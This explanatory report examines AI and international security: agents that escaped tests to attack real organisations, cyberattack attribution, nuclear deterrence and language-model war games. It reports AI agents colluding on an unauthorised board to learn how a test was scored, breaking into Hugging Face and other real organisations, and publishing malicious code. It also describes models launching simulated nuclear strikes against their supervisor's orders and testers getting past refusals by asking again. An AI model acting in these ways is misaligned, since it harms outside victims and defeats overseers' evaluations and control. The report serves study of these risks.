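From 11 to 13 July 2026, unknown attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing on cyber tasks. METR later established that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

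Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. One of the models published a malicious program that ran on 15 outside systems. The company reported a fourth incident in September, and OpenAI disclosed the same month that its agents had probed US government websites.

None of these events set off an international crisis, but a similar one could. Suppose the 700 agents had entered the network of a Chinese ministry. Its investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders searching internal systems and traced them to a company that works for the US armed forces. They would have had no reason to guess that the intruders were trying to understand a test. If Washington had said that the software acted by itself, it would have been giving the same excuse as a guilty government. The incident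 channel that the United States and China announced in September could carry such a message, but only once the laboratory knew what its agents had done, which took OpenAI a week from the end of the attack.

AI is also making attackers harder to identify. Skill used to be a clue, because only a few states could run a complex operation against many victims, but Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. Attackers also steal the digital keys that companies use to access paid AI services. One politically motivated hacker used stolen keys for a month in a campaign against European political parties and media, and the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A state could do the same to make its attack look like the work of a private company, or perhaps of a rival's laboratory.

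Governments can still attribute attacks when the attackers leave other traces. On 11 October 2026 hackers turned up the temperature in commercial refrigerators across France, spoiling food at about 700 sites and starting at least 15 fires. Four weeks later the French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It cited the servers the hackers had used, similarities to the unit's earlier operations and traces of Farsi, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Iran called the accusations baseless, as KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports. By late November no government had blamed anyone for similar attacks in ten other European countries, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). An agent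 that rewrites its own tools and works in any language would leave fewer of the clues the French relied on.

### Do AI-based attacks come from Chinese models?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC in November 2026 that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. As a general statement this is false. GTG-1002, which was apparently Chinese, used Claude, an American model. The Russian group also used Claude, and groups from four countries used Gemini.

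Bessent also gave the attack on the French refrigerators as an example, saying on 12 November, "That was a Chinese model." Yin (2026), in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, objects that he offered no public technical evidence. Yin writes for *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. The evidence that France reportedly cited concerns Iranian hackers and does not mention a model, though Bessent may have had secret intelligence. Iranian hackers may have used a Chinese model, but they did not obviously need one. Specialists told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and the company behind many of the refrigerators said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software.

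His broader worry about Chinese models has more support. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Safeguards hardly impeded the tests. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. An attempt at the 32-step simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, which did not get as far.

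The public record probably also undercounts attacks that use these models, because more skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. Google does not believe the criminals it reported on used Gemini, so it is unclear whose model they used. The reported cases are therefore enough to disprove Bessent's claim that all attacks come from Chinese models, but not to estimate what share do.

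### Attackers and defenders

So far, AI seems to have helped capable attackers do more work, and there is less evidence that it turns beginners into capable attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, set 157 volunteers the same hacking challenges and gave half of them access to leading models. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained people, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

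The trial used models from 2025, all far less capable than Mythos Preview was in April. Half of the people with AI access also had requests refused, which would be less likely with an open-weight model. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do today. State hackers have an advantage over beginners in any case, because they already know what to ask for and can recognise a false result.

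Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, as with the 81 that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox. In a two-week exercise, AISI's staff used several frontier models to search a copy of the institute's research platform, and found and fixed an error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Defenders also have the source code and don't need to hide their searches. Catching an attack in progress is harder. SecurityBrief reports that current models fell well short of working as defenders by themselves on a test by Simbian, a company that sells AI security tools.

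Finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until its owner installs the repair. Suppose a defender with the best closed model finds a flaw in January and the manufacturer issues a repair in February. If open models are four to seven months behind, attackers will become able to find the same flaw themselves sometime between May and August. An owner who updates in March is safe from them, but one who waits until the following January is exposed for five to eight months, and probably longer, because attackers can study the repair to learn what was wrong.

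On that reasoning, AI should favour defenders at large software companies and well-run ministries, which can repair their systems within days or weeks. It favours attackers against factories, water plants and shops that run old equipment for decades, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. A state that wants secrets from a well-defended rival may lose its advantage at the next update, but one that wants to disrupt daily life will still have plenty of targets.

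## Could general AI give one state a decisive military advantage?

General AI could plausibly give one state a large military lead, but a decisive lead over a well-prepared nuclear power looks unlikely, at least in the next several years. No state has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. The evidence on whether AI could provide one comes from forecasts, Cold War history and what engineers know about submarines, missiles and factories. The main disagreement is about whether the leader could build what it needed before its rivals responded.

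The United States already has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces. But as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast, there are limits to what it can force Russia to do, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" upends deterrence and leaves rivals at that state's mercy.

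### The case for a decisive lead

Some writers expect the first state to build superintelligence to dominate all the others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research, and progress speeds up sharply.
2. Whoever gets there first pulls away from everyone else.
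3. The leader keeps control of the systems it builds.
4. The leader uses them to develop weapons that no rival can answer, even with nuclear arms.

The argument fails if any of its four steps fails. If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 percent. Some experts accept most of the argument but expect humans to lose control of superintelligence, in which case no state would win.

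Researchers call a runaway speed-up in AI research an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. They argue that even if the overall gain were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

A speed-up like this makes a lead larger without making it last longer. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and each becomes ten times faster when it automates its research. By the time the follower automates, the leader has had six months at the higher speed and made what would once have been five years of progress. The follower is now much further behind in capability, but it will still have the leader's present systems in six months. That remains true however fast the leader accelerates, as long as the follower can repeat the same steps at the same pace. The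 leader gains more time only if the follower has fewer chips or meets some other obstacle, and it loses time if the follower steals its work. So far the speed-up is much smaller. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic, which would make a six-month lead equal to a year of progress at the old pace.

The best-known argument that a lead in general AI would win wars is Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,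 because the leader would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He adds that even a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

The Iraq example is good evidence that better technology can win a conventional war quickly, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already spent years testing, manufacturing and training with its equipment. Aschenbrenner goes further and predicts that superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines a decisive advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state could try to do this by destroying the weapons, shooting down surviving missiles or cutting the links between leaders and their forces.

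### Finding every submarine and launcher

Nuclear strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". Submarines are the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed one submarine would probably fail.

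AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances and surface wakes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to make detection equipment cheap enough to cover the oceans. Radar and laser satellites would find the submarines, and underwater drones would follow them. But radar can detect a wake only in some conditions and only when the submarine is moving, while lasers need clear weather and reach about 200 metres down.

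Even a very high chance of destroying each submarine may not be enough. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one in time. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, at least one submarine survives to retaliate.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It was never good enough for a splendid first strike. One side could gain a similar advantage again, but the defender can jam the sensors, keep its submarines close to home or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

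Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting through them. Narrowing down where a launcher might be would also reduce the area an attacker had to bomb. But Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, point out that the defender can respond without equally good AI, by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or making the real ones drive faster.

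### The arithmetic of missile defence

Warheads that survive the first strike must still get past the attacker's missile defences. If the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping them all is that probability raised to the power of the number of warheads. With 300 warheads and a 99 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping them all is about 5 percent (0.99^300). For a 90 percent chance that none gets through, the defence must have about a 99.965 percent chance of stopping each warhead, which allows roughly one miss in 2,850.

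| Warheads launched | Chance of stopping each one | Chance that none gets through | Average number that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 99% | 5% | 3 |
| 300 | 99.9% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 300 | 99.965% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 200 (one full submarine) | 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The table also shows how a first strike and a missile defence could work together. If the strike left only ten warheads, a defence that stopped 99 percent of warheads would probably stop all ten. A state with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, would therefore be in danger long before Russia was. But the combination would fail if even one submarine survived.

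No single interceptor is likely to be 99 percent reliable, so the defender would fire several at each warhead. If each had an 80 percent chance of hitting, independently of the others, five would all miss about once in 3,125 times, which is just good enough for the 90 percent goal. Stopping 300 warheads would then take 1,500 interceptors. If each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the defender would have to shoot at 3,300 objects and would need 16,500 interceptors.

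In reality the interceptors' results would be correlated, because a decoy that fools one may fool them all. A defence that works perfectly in 99 attacks out of 100 and fails completely in the other still stops 99 percent of warheads on average, and its chance of stopping all 300 is 99 percent, compared with 5 percent if the results were independent. But when it fails, all 300 warheads arrive, and firing more interceptors of the same kind would not help. Nobody can rehearse a full nuclear attack, so a government could not be sure which kind of defence it had.

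Existing defences are nowhere near this good. They have less than 30 minutes to deal with missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. AI could predict the missiles' paths and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would need data on the rival's decoys to learn the difference, and the rival could hide its decoys or stage misleading tests.

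### Disabling the command network

Cyber attack is the fastest of the three methods, because a state can copy software without building a factory. If an AI lead lasted only a few months, a cyber attack would be the most plausible way to use it. A good enough attack might blind a rival's early warning systems or stop a launch order from reaching its forces.

The effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored its network. It would also have to disable many systems. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, and many critical computers have no connection to outside networks. Isolated computers can still be attacked. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges whose controls were cut off from the internet, but it worked slowly and did not have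 to disable everything at once.

Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attack that cuts a government off from its forces might therefore cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

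The attacker could not test its software on the real target without risking discovery, and the rival might take a discovered intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could test on a copy of the rival's network instead, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

### Fearon's reply and the limits of genius

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest argument against a decisive lead. His definition of AGI includes superintelligence, so his argument is meant to cover very powerful systems. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, and the stronger side usually won. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker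 side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. An AI lead that only made the leading state richer or its army better would not change that. To overcome nuclear deterrence, the leading state would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon thinks rivals could prevent both.

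Many of the possible countermeasures are simple. Besides building decoys and isolating its networks, a state could put missile submarines in its own large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. It could also avoid missile defences by using weapons that do not fly. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. If AI improved those defences, other states would have reason to develop similar weapons.

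Fearon also argues that intelligence cannot make up for missing information. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, no computer can know the result in advance. A first strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together, so even a very good AI could not reliably calculate the strike's chance of success. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI is 100 percent certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would then have to decide whether to risk American cities on that claim.

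*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) extends the argument to conventional war. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. Germany defeated France in 1940 by misleading the Allies about its main advance and attacking through the Ardennes, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might find the best gamble available and still lose. Weisiger also doubts that battlefield victory would settle much by itself, since the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength.

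Acting unpredictably protects a weaker army only while its opponent lacks the forces to cover every possibility. If the army chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, an AI will guess wrong half the time, but a state with enough drones can watch both routes. The case for a decisive lead is therefore stronger if it relies on the state vastly outproducing its rivals as well as outsmarting them.

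Both Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group also mention weapons that nobody can yet imagine. Fearon objects that we can't compare policies if we assume AI could have any power the laws of physics allow. That is a good reason not to plan around the assumption, but it does not prove that such weapons are impossible. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds.

### Cheap weapons and fast factories

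Pimpale challenges Fearon mainly on cost, arguing that first strikes have been out of reach mostly because the necessary equipment is too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender goes broke first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without good AI still paid $1 million per missile, the AI leader could win by building more.

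But this example requires AI to reduce the cost of military hardware by a factor of 100, while he thinks AI could reduce it by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

Even a tenfold reduction in cost looks difficult. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To cut total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to cut production costs, which include materials and physical labour, by 68 to 80 percent. But Pimpale argues that components can become much cheaper too. For example, a device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

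Decoys could matter more than any of these savings. On the earlier assumptions, stopping a missile with one warhead and ten convincing decoys would take 55 interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost $5.5 million, far more than the $1 million missile and its decoys, unless the decoys were very expensive. If AI could pick out the real warhead, five interceptors, costing $500,000, would be enough. The leader would then have the advantage that Pimpale describes.

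It would still need time to build the system. Dumbacher (2025) points out in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AGI has no military effect until someone integrates it with hardware or infrastructure. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured, and then people have to make thousands of decisions about how soldiers will use it. AI could shorten some of this work, especially design and simulation, but satellites still have to reach orbit and crews still have to train.

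Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove much of the delay. He thinks the leading economy could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year, it would be almost 14 times its original size after a decade. The United States already has roughly that economic advantage over Russia, and it has not been able to dictate to Moscow.

Weapons factories might grow faster than the whole economy. But a state that started at 100 interceptors a year and doubled its production rate every year would need more than seven years to build the 16,500 in the example above. If it doubled the rate every three months, it would still need more than two years. A rival six months behind in AI would have matched the AI systems the leader started with long before then, and would probably have noticed the satellite or interceptor launches.

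These figures are only illustrations, and a faster transition could change the conclusion. Lalwani accepts that very rapid AI progress might undermine the view of deterrence she shares with Winter-Levy, which assumes that rivals have time to respond. A lead of several years, combined with reliable detection of submarines and decoys, would be much more dangerous than a lead of a few months. There is no public evidence that any state has such a lead or such detection capabilities.

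### A lead that a rival believes in

Mitre's warning that governments may act on mistaken beliefs holds even if an AI lead could never be decisive. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the RAND collection, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close it is. Weisiger similarly argues that the race would destabilise politics mainly if leaders accepted exaggerated claims about what AI could do.

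Uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed can deter the state leading in AI and still alarm its rival. Suppose both governments believe that a strike by the leading state would have a 20 percent chance of disarming the other. The leading state has good reason not to try, because it would face an 80 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. But for its rival, a 20 percent chance of being disarmed is far too high to ignore.

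The rival might respond by building more weapons, hiding them better or preparing to launch them as soon as its sensors detected an attack. It might also consider attacking the leader's AI programme. Pimpale expects such fears to affect policy before any state has built the equipment for a first strike. Horowitz (2026) finds that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability appear more likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

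Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrence, including by deploying more strategic weapons. AI is only one possible cause of these perceived gaps. More weapons would make a disarming strike harder, but preparing to launch them on warning of an attack would leave leaders only minutes to find out whether an alarm was false.

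## Does AI advice make war and nuclear escalation more likely?

Nobody has yet shown that advice from an AI model makes a real government more likely to go to war. In simulated crises, language models often threaten to use nuclear weapons and occasionally use them, but the results depend heavily on the model, the instructions and the rules of the simulation. None of the main experiments tested whether human leaders escalate more with a model's advice than without it. The concern therefore rests partly on these simulations and partly on what is known about how people behave when they rely on machines under pressure.

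### The first games with language models

Even before language models, war games that left many decisions to computers were more likely than others to end in nuclear use. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested whether language models would follow the same pattern. They invented eight countries with conflicting goals, and in each game one model controlled all eight. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points (an invasion, a cyber attack and a neutral start), 150 games in all.

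The researchers gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral games rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per neutral game, and the raw GPT-4 about 20. The raw GPT-4 once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Some scores jumped by more than half in one day, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when.

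The weights let one nuclear strike cancel out thirty peaceful acts, so a country can have a positive score even if most of its actions are peaceful. Every model's score was higher at the end than at the start, but most of these increases were too small to rule out chance. The better-supported findings are that all the models escalated at the beginning and that none clearly de-escalated afterwards.

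*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, on a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, and each model played 80 games per set-up. (The conference version had only 107 experts in 21 teams.) The researchers compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions, rather than using an escalation score.

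GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models held fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let a new AI weapon pick targets more often. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a bad sign for any government hoping to have a model imitate a particular foreign leader.

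Later models have not clearly improved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and got results similar to those of Rivera's group. Some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

### Frontier models as nuclear leaders

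*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, is the study that attracted the most attention. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions were placed on a numerical scale from complete surrender (−95) to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

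Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The first figure probably overstates how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because it includes every action at 450 or above, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats. A model that threatened cities without first using a tactical weapon would therefore count as having used one.

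All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's random accidents then escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a warning, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

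GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when it faced a deadline. Without one, it reached the 450 level in one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight games. A safety test without time pressure would have made it look harmless. However, the deadline games also had more alarming scenarios, such as a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

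The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of each turn, so they could learn that restraint lost them territory. One briefing told the player that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". A model that attacks after reading this may only be following its briefing. Falling far enough behind also meant losing the game, whereas a real government usually survives giving up a disputed island.

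### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, with no opponent or scoring. It was a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on language-model systems for military decisions. Eight American and Chinese models answered 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios five times each, giving about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons.

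In those scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the model that most often chose not to escalate at all.

These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because he counted games and Jensen's group counted single answers. If a player had a 10 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 79 percent of 15-turn games (1 − 0.9^15). The studies differ in too many other ways for Jensen's to count as a replication of Payne's, although both tested GPT-5.2.

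The most useful finding for a headquarters is that the answers were unstable. All five attempts agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. If a model recommends a conventional response four times in five and a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably see the conventional answer and assume the model always gives it. If five officers ask separately, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one gets the nuclear answer.

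Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike made three models choose these options more often. Jensen's group also cites a test in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### What a game can show about advice

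A model's move in a game shows what it tends to write in response to a certain prompt. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games are not evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suggest that the models' aggression comes from their training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer writers have explained how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, so a model trained on public text would learn the threats without the doubts.

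Rivera's group had already suggested something similar, and it is plausible, but neither group tested it. Training on human feedback seems to have the opposite effect, since the base version of GPT-4 was by far the most violent model in the 2024 study and the finished version was one of the calmest. The games themselves may also contribute. An article in War on the Rocks notes that war games also give human players a strong bias towards action.

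The bigger difference between these games and a real headquarters is that the model was in command in the games by Rivera and Payne, whereas in a system like Maven it advises and a person decides. To find out whether such advice makes war more likely, researchers would need to give it to some teams of officials but not others, and compare their decisions. Until someone does, the games are good evidence that governments should not let today's models make such decisions alone, but much weaker evidence about what happens when models advise.

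### Deference, speed and false reports

People may follow a machine's advice without properly checking it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew accepted the classification and shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. Rivera's group warns that leaders overwhelmed with information could come to rely on a model in the same way, until it was in practice making the decisions. Fear of blame makes this worse, because officials can defend a mistake more easily if the model recommended it than if they overruled the model.

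AI could also leave leaders with less time to decide. If a model analyses a report in two minutes instead of ten, a president gains eight minutes to think, but that gain can disappear if the other side speeds up too. A government that knows its rival can plan and launch a strike within an hour cannot spend a day working out whether troop movements are an exercise. Each side then has a reason to act on its first assessment, and neither has time to correct a mistake. Payne's results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a model's advice may also change under a deadline, when officials have the least time to question it.

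Bad information is a third danger. An enemy, or a country that wanted two others to fight, could spread forged videos and reports of a mobilisation. If a model summarises a thousand documents and fifty of them repeat the same forgery, it may present them as fifty independent confirmations. Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries can manipulate frontier models directly with carefully worded inputs, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. False reports sometimes come from a government's own side, as they may in the PLA.

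### Could better analysis prevent wars?

Others argue that AI advice could make war less likely, because wars often start when leaders misjudge each other and AI could help them judge more accurately. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose an AI race, accept that advanced AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and reasoning errors that lead to miscalculation.

James Fearon set out part of the logic in 1995. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, so it expects 65 from a war (75 − 10) and will not accept less in a deal. State B thinks its chance is 60 percent, so it expects 50. Together they want at least 115, but there is only 100 to divide. Now suppose better analysis convinces both that A's chance is 65 percent. A expects 55 from a war and B expects 25, so any deal that gives A between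 55 and 75 is at least as good for both as fighting.

But the two sides have to reach the same estimate, and neither wants to reveal its secret weapons to help the other do so. AI also makes strength harder to judge, because nobody can count it like missiles. Governments that rely on different models may also get different advice. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen's group found statistically significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models. Accurate information can also encourage an attack, for example by showing that a rival's missile launchers are briefly exposed.

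The evidence that models give steadier analysis is mixed. Claude's predictions in Payne's games were quite good, with two-thirds falling within 50 points of the opponent's actual move on the ladder. Some of the worst mistakes came at the end of a game, when an opponent suddenly changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to victory and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

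A lack of emotion may not be an advantage either. Payne suggests that intense fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back from war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a model has no such fear to restrain it. According to Rendall's group, he has argued elsewhere that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in that crisis that the officials avoided.

AI models are most likely to help well before a crisis, when analysts have days to check the results. Analysts can use them to compare intelligence reports, look for unquestioned assumptions or prepare ways to back down. The same models are much riskier when a leader has ten minutes and only one summary to read.

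### Early warning and the order to launch

Nuclear forces could use AI to detect an attack, to advise leaders on how to respond or to launch the weapons. Early warning would mainly use narrow AI to look for missiles in satellite and radar data. A person can still check a mistaken warning against other sensors, but if a launch system makes a mistake, there may be no time to correct it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence what those people believe.

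Warning systems have a basic statistical problem because real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. The table shows the probability that an alarm is real under different hypothetical conditions.

| Conditions | Chance of an attack on a given day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
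| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, system works as usual | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, system makes more mistakes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

The last row is the most worrying. In a crisis, both sides move their forces, test equipment and jam signals, so a system trained on peacetime data may make many more mistakes. Leaders would also be more willing to believe an alarm, even though it might be much less reliable than they thought. They could not easily check its reliability beforehand, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test the system on.

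On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. A program trained only to recognise the flash of a rocket engine could not have reasoned as Petrov did. A general-purpose model might have, because it could have learned from the many books on strategy that a first strike would be massive. But if it had also learned from those books that hesitation is fatal, it might have advised treating the alarm as real.

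### The dead hand

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system known in the West as the "dead hand", is the best-known step towards automatic launch. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, while the system checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and lost contact, it gave a small crew in a deep bunker the authority to launch. The crew could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

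Rendall and colleagues call the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. If the officers' account is right, it is only a partial precedent, because people still had to take the final step. A crew could have refused, though one that had lost contact with Moscow and believed nuclear weapons were exploding might not have hesitated for long.

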